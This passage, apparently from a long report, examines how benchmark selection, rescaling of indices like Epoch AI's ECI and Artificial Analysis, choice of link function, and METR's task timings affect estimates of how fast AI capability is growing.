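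Benchmarks with a high discrimination (α) also count for more. Close to the best fit, each benchmark pulls a model's estimate towards the capability that its own score implies. In a least-squares fit, the strength of that pull is roughly

weight ∝ (α p(1 − p))²

where p is the expected score. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on the ECI, but their α values are 0.21 and 0.08. For a model at that difficulty, least squares would give ARC-AGI about seven times the weight of WeirdML. This makes sense if both tests measure the same ability, because ARC-AGI then provides more information about it. If they measure different skills, the estimate mostly reflects skill at visual puzzles.

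Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much duplicate benchmarks can change a ranking of models. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They then added four exact copies of one benchmark and recalculated the ranking, repeating this for eight different benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 1.9 places with a method similar to the one behind the ECI, and by 5.9 places with a simple average of standardised scores.

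Their remedy is to give a benchmark less weight if its written description resembles those of many others. This reduced the average movement to 0.6 places, although the largest single movement was still 44 places. When few models had scores on the copies, the remedy could also give the whole group of similar tests too little weight for a model that had taken only some of them. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the tests it had taken, solved that problem.

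Exact copies are an artificial case, but an index can easily include the same benchmark under several testers' names. When Lin and Lin added outside testers' measurements of thirteen benchmarks, these benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 34% to 44%.

None of this is a reason to use fewer benchmarks. Going from ten benchmarks to the full collection made the fitted ranking better at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the fit. The choice of weights made almost no difference to those predictions, so we can't use predictive accuracy to decide which weights are right. Moving two places among 354 configurations would hardly affect a growth rate over several years. The weights affect the trend more if the skill given extra weight is improving faster or slower than the others.

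### An example with two skills

Suppose capability consists of two skills, knowledge and coding, and three frontier models come out a year apart. Both skills improve equally in the first year, and coding speeds up in the second. One index uses three knowledge tests and one coding test, and a second index adds two more coding tests to these. For simplicity, every test has the same α and equal weight, so a model's capability is the average over the tests.

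| | Knowledge | Coding | Index with 3 knowledge tests, 1 coding test | Index with 3 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model after one year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model after two years | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Growth per year | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.55 |

The two extra coding tests raise the growth rate by 16%, although no model has changed.

A real fit also estimates the α of each test, which can account for a constant difference in pace between skills. If coding had always improved twice as fast as knowledge, the fit could give the coding tests twice the α, and one number per model would reproduce all the scores. Adding coding tests would then not change the growth rate, as long as the anchor stayed the same. The mix of tests affects the growth rate when one skill speeds up or slows down relative to the other, as in the table, or when some models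 are unusually good at one skill.

The ECI's two anchors partly hide this effect. If the first and last models in the example were anchors set 20 points apart, the average growth rate would be 10 points a year with either set of tests. But the extra coding tests would lower the middle model from 8.4 points to 7.3, so progress would look slower in the first year and faster in the second. Similarly, the real ECI rises by exactly 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, released 14 months later, whichever benchmarks it includes. The choice of benchmarks still affects how fast progress looks outside those 14 months compared with within them, which is one way new reasoning tests could make progress appear to accelerate.

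Scores on real benchmarks rise at very different rates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted straight lines to the scores of 19 models on five tests. Scores rose 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. An average of these two tests could rise at any rate in between, depending on the weights. Part of the gap comes from the tests' difficulty rather than the skills involved, because models already did well on MMLU and had less room to improve.

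### Is one number enough?

The choice of benchmarks would matter much less if they all measured the same underlying ability, and models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. But Epoch AI also points out that some of this correlation only reflects the passage of time, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even tests of unrelated skills will correlate if developers have improved both skills.

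Whole indices also rank models similarly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared measures for 20 models and found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 between the Artificial Analysis index and the others, including the ECI. The lowest was with LMArena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. However, growth rates depend on the size of the differences between models, which rank correlations don't measure.

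Principal component analysis can show what a single ranking of models leaves unexplained. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its main benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, so it looks like general capability.

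The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models with a high value on it do well on computer use and simulated office work, but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Claudiness is small, but it affects the ECI's unit because one anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is among the five models with the most of it and the other, GPT-5, is among the five with the least. More tests of computer use would tend to narrow the estimated gap between them. The ECI always rescales that gap to 20 points, so narrowing it by 10% would raise growth rates elsewhere on the scale by about 11%.

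Epoch AI considers two explanations for why one component dominates. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated skills separately because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. But the growth rate should apply roughly to untested skills only if there is one underlying ability. Otherwise it describes just the skills developers have worked on, which probably include whatever popular benchmarks measure. Claudiness is weak evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

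Krakauer investigated whether the general component has become weaker over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, with 42% of the possible scores available. Comparing results over time is difficult because the set of informative tests keeps changing. Krakauer calls this a "moving battery", after the psychologists' term for a set of tests.

On five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, the general component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers began to pursue different designs. Higher scores could also explain it. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models approach the maximum, the real differences between them shrink while the noise in the scores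 may not. That would weaken the correlations even if no one were specialising.

The evidence for a second component is weaker still. Krakauer compared the results with randomly shuffled data in seven analyses, and none found a second component distinguishable from chance. Only four models released after September 2024 had complete scores, too few for the same test. These data therefore support a strong general component but don't show whether it has weakened.

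The share of variation in scores that one number can explain also depends on the tests. Krakauer's general component explains 90% of the variation across all 19 models with complete scores, compared with about half in Epoch AI's analysis, which includes games, computer-aided design and computer use. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of which came from a set of safety tests. It found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Models with stronger reasoning got lower scores on one of the safety tests, WMDP, because it measures dangerous knowledge and counts a refusal or a failure to answer as a success. An average that included WMDP would therefore record some of these models' progress as decline.

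### When an index changes its tests

Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index as models improve, so its published scores are on several different scales. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used archived copies of the firm's website to identify three named versions of the index since 2024 and at least five further changes of scale under an unchanged name. When they compared the same models before and after such a change, the median ratio of the new score to the old one was between 0.56 and 0.88.

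Changes of this size can hide progress or make it look like a decline. Suppose the best model scores 60, and its successor would score 70 on the same scale. If the firm changes the scale between the two releases and the ratio is 0.88, the successor scores about 62, so most of the measured improvement disappears. If the ratio is 0.56, the successor scores about 39, and the series falls steeply.

Artificial Analysis announces many of the changes it makes under what the economists call an "unchanged name", and it numbers smaller updates too. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or less on version 4.0, released in January 2026, compared with 73 on the previous version. In September 2026, version 4.2 added two tests of professional work and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it.

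Even small updates can affect comparisons over a few months. The highest score rose from 60 in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, to 63 in August on version 4.1.1. But the August update replaced the AI models that grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis reported that this raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged. Some of the three-point increase may therefore come from the change of graders.

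The scale can also change within a version. In version 5.0.1, 15% of the index comes from AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Each model gets a rating based partly on how its work compares with other models' work. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, and says it may change these reference values as models improve. Such changes help keep the index useful for choosing between current models, but they make the published scores less suitable for measuring growth.

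### Rebuilding a common scale

Zhang and colleagues repaired the series in two ways. The simpler is chain-linking, which uses the models that appear both before and after a change. It describes each published score as

log(score of model m at date t) = qₘ + rₜ

where qₘ is the model's quality, which stays the same, and rₜ is a shift that applies to every model at date t. If all scores fall by a third because the firm has changed the scale, rₜ absorbs the fall and the estimates of quality stay put. The method works well when a change multiplies all scores by about the same factor. It works less well when new tests favour some models over others.

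For their main results, the economists went back to the individual benchmark scores and combined them with a form of item response theory. They treated a benchmark as a new test whenever more than half of the models' scores on it had changed between two archived copies and the median change was at least one percentage point. This gave them 40 tests with at least 15 models each, from general-knowledge exams in 2024 to work in a computer terminal in 2026. They converted percentage scores to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), after limiting them to between 0.5% and 99.5%, standardised the results and fitted the equation

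y = a + λθ + error

where y is the converted score and θ is the model's capability. The constant a reflects how easy the test is, and λ is its discrimination.

GPT-4o from May 2024 is one of the models that link the old tests to the new ones, with results on 17 tests spanning 2024 to 2026. The economists set its capability to zero and used the standard deviation among models on sale as the unit. On this scale, the capability of the best available model rose by about one unit a year. The median uncertainty in a model's capability was 0.12 units, or about six weeks of progress. The ranking was almost the same as with chain-linking (correlation 0.99).

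Even a consistent scale depends on which tests it uses. The economists also estimated how strongly buyers respond to capability. Using only knowledge tests lowered that estimate by about 10%, and using only tests of agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps, lowered it by 30%.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the ECI is more reassuring. To predict how fast an existing model loses market share, they multiplied buyers' response to capability by the growth in rivals' capability. The unit of capability cancels out in this product, so it allows a fair comparison between scales. For models with scores on both, the predicted loss was 2.27 log points a year with the rebuilt scale and 2.34 with the ECI, a difference of about 3%. However, the two scales aren't fully independent. Both have drawn on GPQA Diamond and versions of Terminal-Bench, so they could agree because their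 tests share a bias.

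## Is a point on the index always the same amount of capability?

Comparing growth rates means comparing a rise at one level of capability with a rise at another. A faster rise on the index in 2025 than in 2023 means faster progress only if a point stood for the same amount of capability in both years. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts everywhere on the scale. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

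Calling one model better than another requires only a ranking. Saying that progress sped up or slowed down, or that one jump was twice as large as another, requires an interval scale, on which every point is the same amount of capability. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which the ECI doesn't have.

Stretching a scale unevenly can change the size of every jump while leaving the order of the models intact. Ho and colleagues provide a formula that does this, because it converts their capability units to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

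time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability units | Rise | Time horizon from the formula | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.68 | 46 minutes | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 minutes | 135 minutes |

The jump from o1 to GPT-5 is about half as large as the jump from GPT-4 to o1 in capability units, but about three times as large in minutes. Measurement error can't explain the difference, since both scales contain the same information. Steady growth in capability units is exponential growth in minutes, so whether AI progress is steady or explosive depends on which scale is closer to what we mean by capability.

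### The link function sets the size of a step

In the ECI, the size of a step depends on the link function, the curve that relates capability to score. Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. The second model scores 23 percentage points higher than the first, and the third only 15 points higher than the second. On the logistic curve the two steps are equal, because capability is measured by the logarithm of the odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. The next two steps of the same size lead to 95% and 98%, so the gains in raw score keep shrinking.

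Other curves give different step sizes. The table below shows the size of two other steps under four link functions, with the step from 50% to 73% as the unit. The last function, exp(−e^(−x)), is a lopsided S-curve that approaches 100% more slowly than it leaves 0%.

| Link function | Step from 73% to 88% | Step from 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Normal curve (probit) | 0.92 | 1.11 |
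| Logistic curve | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| Lopsided S-curve | 1.14 | 2.06 |

The three S-shaped curves roughly agree in the middle of the range. Near the top, the same four-point gain can be a sixth the size of the first step or twice its size, depending on the curve.

A logistic model can turn small differences between high scores into large differences on its scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted such a model to the answers of 77 AI models on a safety benchmark called Anthropic Red Team. The 67 AI models that scored above 95% were within five percentage points of each other, but their estimated positions on the scale ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

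The choice of curve also affects how two tests compare. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) took six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, transformed them in several ways, and fitted a line from the old test to the new one each time. A slope of 1 means differences between models are the same size on both tests. The slope was 0.98 with the logistic transformation, 1.04 with the normal curve and 1.31 with raw scores. With the logarithm of the score it was 1.98, so the same models appeared about twice as far apart on the new test as on the old one.

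Six models are too few to establish that the logistic curve is right, even though its slope is closest to 1. The 95% confidence interval for that slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 23 models. Costa also points out that the true slope need not be 1, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and more demanding reasoning.

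### The same curve for every benchmark

In the August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argued that such problems are built into every current measure of AI capability. Lewis starts with the link function. A model that scores 88% on a benchmark is three units above one that scores 27% only because a logistic curve is used to convert between scores and capability. Lewis compares this to IQ scores, which test designers fit to a bell curve, so the distance from 85 to 100 equals the distance from 100 to 115 because the designers defined the scale that way.

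Lewis considers the choice between reasonable curves a fairly minor problem, because it would change the distance between two similar models but not the broad rise over several years. The bigger problem is that the fit gives every benchmark a curve with the same basic shape, which difficulty and discrimination (α) can only shift and stretch.

The example with an easy and a hard test from the beginning of the report shows what this assumption does. The models Old, Middle and New had capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, so the two steps were equal. Now replace each capability C with C²/4, which gives 0, 1 and 4. The order is the same, but the second step is three times as large as the first. To keep the predictions unchanged, we also have to rewrite the curves. If K is the new capability, the expected scores are

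Easy: σ(2√K)

Hard: σ(2√K − 3)

Middle has K = 1, which gives 88% on Easy and 27% on Hard. New has K = 4, which gives 98% and 73%. These are the same scores as before. We can rewrite the curves in this way for any number of models and benchmarks, and for any transformation of the scale that preserves order, so we can't use benchmark scores to distinguish the two scales. The requirement that every benchmark follow a logistic curve rules out the second scale, because the rewritten curves aren't logistic. If each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

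Lewis doubts the requirement, seeing no obvious reason why, on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% should take the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. A benchmark made of some easy tasks and some very hard ones, for instance, would have a plateau in the middle of its curve. Real scores plotted against the ECI also follow an S-curve much more closely on some benchmarks than on others.

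The assumption matters for growth rates because benchmarks change along with the models. If progress slows while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of capability than the last, small improvements produce large gains in score, and progress could look steady. The ECI can in principle correct for this by giving the new benchmarks a higher α, but it can separate a steeper benchmark from a faster-improving model only if the shape of the curve is already known. Lewis suspects that something similar contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

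### School tests joined across grades

The closest precedent in human testing is vertical scaling, where psychometricians join tests for different school grades into one scale to measure how much children learn each year. According to Lewis, this is notoriously difficult. With some methods, children appear to learn less each year as they get older, and with others they appear to learn more. There is little evidence to show which method is right.

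For example, suppose that Years 3 and 4 take Test 1, Years 4 and 5 take Test 2, and Years 5 and 6 take Test 3. On each test, a typical pupil from the lower year scores 50% and a typical pupil from the upper year scores 73%. The raw gains are identical, but the tests may have different units, so we need pupils who took two tests to compare the units. Suppose a weaker Year 4 pupil scores 65% on Test 1 and a stronger one scores 80%, and the same two pupils score 40% and 60% on Test 2.

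The difference in ability between these two pupils is the same whichever test they take. With a straight line as the link function, that difference is 15 percentage points on Test 1 and 20 on Test 2, so a point on Test 2 represents 0.75 times as much ability as a point on Test 1. The 23-point gain from Year 4 to Year 5 is therefore 0.75 times as large as the gain from Year 3 to Year 4. The other curves give different ratios. If two Year 5 pupils show the same pattern on Tests 2 and 3, the amount of ability a point represents changes by the same factor again.

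| Link function | Growth, Year 3 to 4 | Growth, Year 4 to 5 | Growth, Year 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Logistic curve | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lopsided S-curve | 1 | 1.13 | 1.27 |

The same scores can therefore mean that learning slows down sharply, stays almost steady or speeds up, depending on which of the three curves is used. We can't choose between the curves by how well they fit, because all three reproduce every score in the example to within about one percentage point. They give different results because the pupils who link two tests are in the upper part of one test's curve and the middle of the next test's. The comparison therefore depends on how the curve bends between those places, and each further link multiplies the error.

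The ECI depends on links of the same kind, because models that do well on an older benchmark are often the first to get moderate scores on a newer one. It is better protected against errors than the school example, since many benchmarks overlap at any time and models fall at different points on their curves. Some of the errors should cancel unless the curves are all wrong in the same direction. A trend over two years also needs fewer links than one that starts with GPT-2.

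### Rasch models and Mokken scaling

Lewis describes two solutions, each with a drawback. One is the Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which every question has the same discrimination. If that discrimination, α, is set to 1, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every question, hard or easy. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that gaining 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent.

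A point on the ECI doesn't multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, because the benchmarks differ in discrimination. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI but only by about 2.2 on WeirdML. To build a Rasch version, in which the factor would be the same, Epoch AI would have to find benchmarks of nearly equal discrimination that still covered the whole range from weak to strong models.

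Assuming that all tasks discriminate equally may have little effect on ability estimates within a single benchmark. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. A model that let discrimination vary by task fitted the results better than the Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, but the abilities estimated by the two models correlated at 0.995. Every agent in these data took every task, unlike in the ECI, where AI models from different years have few benchmarks in common.

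Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and equal steps in those odds need not be equal steps in the ability people care about. If one person gets six out of ten mathematics problems right and another gets four, the first person's odds of a correct answer (3 to 2) are 2.25 times the second's (2 to 3), but hardly anyone would conclude that the first person is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

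The other option is Mokken scaling, which replaces the fixed curve with the weaker assumption that a better test-taker never has a lower chance of success on any question. As a result, it can rank test-takers but can't measure the distances between them. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists two other assumptions that such models still need. The questions must measure one dimension, and they must be locally independent, meaning that once ability is taken into account, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another.

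Benchmarks provide good evidence for ranking models by capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, although some agreement is inevitable because the index includes those benchmarks.

The ECI makes stronger assumptions than Mokken scaling, so it can produce distances, but it lacks the Rasch model's constant odds. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, points out that ability in such a framework is whatever the statistical model defines it to be. Two AI models with the same percentage of correct answers can get different abilities if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination.

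The distances on the index also depend on benchmark scores rising gradually with capability. Suppose instead that every benchmark had a sharp threshold, so that models below it scored 0% and models above it scored 100%. We would know that a model that passed ten benchmarks was better than one that passed nine, but not how far apart the benchmarks were. Lewis takes this objection from the psychologist Joel Michell, who found it suspicious that a supposed interval scale would disappear if the tests became perfectly precise. Lewis isn't fully convinced, because a test with a smooth curve may provide more information than one with a threshold. That defence works only if the smoothness reflects ability rather than noise.

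### How much the data can settle

Three results seem to support the ECI's scale, but each leaves room for a different one.

Ho and colleagues tried a cut-off straight line in place of the logistic curve. The line explained slightly more of the variation, while two other measures of fit, AIC and BIC, slightly favoured the logistic curve. The scores are therefore compatible with both of these rather different assumptions. The comparison does not test whether the two curves produce the same growth rate, and as the school example shows, two curves can fit almost equally well and still imply different growth.

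Better data could in principle show which curve fits best. Lewis notes that chess organisations switched from the normal to the logistic curve for Elo ratings because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves differ most when one side is much stronger, which for AI models means scores close to 0% or 100%, and those scores are the least informative.

Lewis also found that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so replacing every score with its rank gives a very similar chart. The broad upward trend therefore doesn't depend on the exact distances between scores, which could still be wrong. Lewis explains that ranks would be a bad measure of progress because they depend on how often companies release models. A company that split one large improvement into 100 small releases would raise the top rank by 100 instead of by 1.

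A correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a large number of models have scores spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the squares of those scores correlate with the originals at 0.97. But if the models came out at regular intervals, in order of score, the original scores would show steady growth, while the squared scores would grow three times as fast in the second half of the period as in the first.

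The match with METR's time horizon is the most informative of the three, because METR uses its own tasks and measures them in human working time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measurements, then tested it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much more likely to occur by chance with so few.

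The result shows that an index built from many benchmarks captures something that also determines performance on long software tasks. It also suggests that equal steps on the ECI multiply the time horizon by equal factors. But it can't show that either scale measures capability in equal steps. The ECI greatly understates recent progress if capability is proportional to the time horizon itself, but is about right if capability is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon.

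Lewis gives a reason to prefer the logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, the step between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings, which seems far more reasonable. People may also need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, in which case exponential growth in the time horizon would partly reflect how humans work. But what seems reasonable depends on a judgement about what capability means, and that judgement can't be derived from the data.

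The two measures are also less independent than they look. METR uses a logistic curve too, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, so both scales share an assumption about how success rises with ability. If that assumption distorts distances in the same way on both scales, they will agree despite the distortion.

### Epoch AI's position

Epoch AI says in its documentation that "the ECI scale is linear", meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and that a change in a trend's slope means faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

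A point on the index is always the same amount of capability in one sense. The index is constructed so that, on any one benchmark, ten more points multiply the expected odds of success by the same factor at every level. Two such jumps may still not be equally impressive, and it is hard to see how anyone could check. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, Falcon-180B is 9.6 points above Falcon-40B, and GPT-5 is 9.2 points above o1, with both OpenAI models at their medium thinking setting. Falcon-180B solves 54% of the school word problems in GSM8K, compared with 25% for Falcon-40B. GPT-5 solves 87% of the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME, compared with 73% for o1. These gains are nearly equal on the index, but the benchmark scores don't show whether they are equally impressive.

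Lewis calls such claims malformed, because any rescaling that keeps the order would fit the scores equally well. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method behind the ECI, commented on a draft of the essay, though Lewis notes that this doesn't imply agreement. One commenter on the published essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. That is compatible with the essay but doesn't establish which unit is right.

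Lewis's conclusion is probably too strong if it means that all scales are equally good. Lewis concedes that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. People can also rank some gaps with confidence, even if they can't measure them. Nobody thinks that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress before it, and that rules out many possible scales. The scales that remain curve only gently relative to the ECI, and a claim about growth is stronger the more of them it holds on. A 10% rise in the growth rate would disappear if points near the top of the scale represented 10% less capability than points lower down, while a doubling would disappear only if they represented half as much.

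### When the assumptions hold but the data are thin

Even if every benchmark followed the assumed curve, the estimates could still be wrong. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They used three common IRT models to generate artificial results, based on question characteristics and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They then compared how well four methods recovered the true values across 18,000 simulated conditions.

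The established methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. Benchmarks usually have many more questions than models, the reverse of human exams, and models' capabilities are often skewed or clustered. Bulut reports that question parameters were estimated poorly with 30 test-takers.

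These results apply less directly to the ECI, which treats each benchmark as a single question and therefore has more models than questions. But its models are no more evenly distributed than those in the simulations, and most of their scores are missing.

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues also recommend that researchers simulate data from their fitted model and check whether the method recovers the values they put in. Bulut did this with 160 simulated leaderboards of coding agents, and the estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. Researchers can use this check to find out whether they have too few data, but not whether the curve has the wrong shape, because the simulated scores come from the same curve that the method assumes.

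### Comparisons that need only an order

Some statements about the pace of AI hold on any scale that ranks the models correctly. If one company's model first passes GPT-5 in March and another's does so in September, the second company is six months behind at that level. Stretching the scale changes the number of points between the models but not the dates. We can also compare how long two companies took to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, because both covered the same interval, however many points it spans.

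Ho and colleagues estimate the time gaps between leading models indirectly, from differences in capability scores. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, which is a little over four months at 0.55 units a year. This calculation assumes that a unit at the frontier takes as long to gain as an average unit since 2023. Measuring the delay from release dates avoids that assumption, but it still depends on ranking the models correctly, and a noisy score can shift the date on which a company appears to catch up.

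No such method can show that the frontier as a whole has sped up. The frontier reaches each level of the index only once, so comparing its speed in two periods always means comparing its progress over different parts of the scale.

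## How does METR's time horizon change when its tasks change?

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, an easily understood unit. A model's horizon depends on the tasks used but not on how other models scored. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about five and a half months to a little over four, although most of the tasks stayed the same.

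### From human working time to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks, each eight hours long. The team wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

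METR measured how long its tasks take by timing skilled professionals on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after 30 minutes and after two hours give a length of one hour. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable time. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours long because everyone was given eight hours, and a model passes a task if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for about eight hours.

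Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model separately, the researchers fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time and σ is the logistic function, as in the ECI. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In the 2025 data, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families don't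 dominate.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from model scores. Adding a new model can therefore change older models' ECI scores but not their time horizons. However, any error in the human times directly affects the horizons.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of frontier models. The horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. According to the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

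Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. If the human time estimated for every task were twice the true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more harmful because they can change the doubling time.

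METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on its own tasks. SWE-bench Verified comes with estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who already knows the code. METR had contractors try four repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, but the analysis had assumed 3.9 minutes. Two repairs labelled as taking one to four hours took about as long as expected.

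The time horizon grows faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 has 51 and 39 minutes. SWE-bench Verified's labels understate the length of short tasks by a factor of about eight, which makes weak models look weaker than they are. Only six repairs were timed, but they suggest that much of the faster growth came from these labels.

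### The points for GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR first tried to measure the trend with HCAST and RE-Bench alone. The data included only two models from 2023, and excluding them shortened the doubling time from about six months to about three. METR then wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the series back to GPT-2.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
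| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |

GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's agent software, so METR gave it a zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. METR considered this reasonable because GPT-3, a far stronger model, attempted those tasks and failed them all. Removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

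The horizons of both models therefore depend almost entirely on SWAA. Scores of zero on longer tasks show only that a horizon is short, not whether it is two seconds or ten. The SWAA scores of 40% and 65% are far enough from the floor to distinguish between such horizons.

Lucky guesses can lengthen a model's time horizon, because some SWAA tasks offer four options and METR's equation does not correct for guessing. If all SWAA tasks had four options, GPT-2's score of 40% would fall to 20% after correction, and with a β of 1 its horizon would shrink by a factor of about 2.7. The real effect must be smaller, since other SWAA tasks involve completing a line of code or doing a sum. Kwa and colleagues found that guessing changes only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to the overall results.

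The GPT-3 in the table is also a substitute. OpenAI had withdrawn the original, so METR tested davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted it at the original's release date. If davinci-002 is better than the original, growth since 2020 looks slower than it was, as with Ho and colleagues' "GPT-3".

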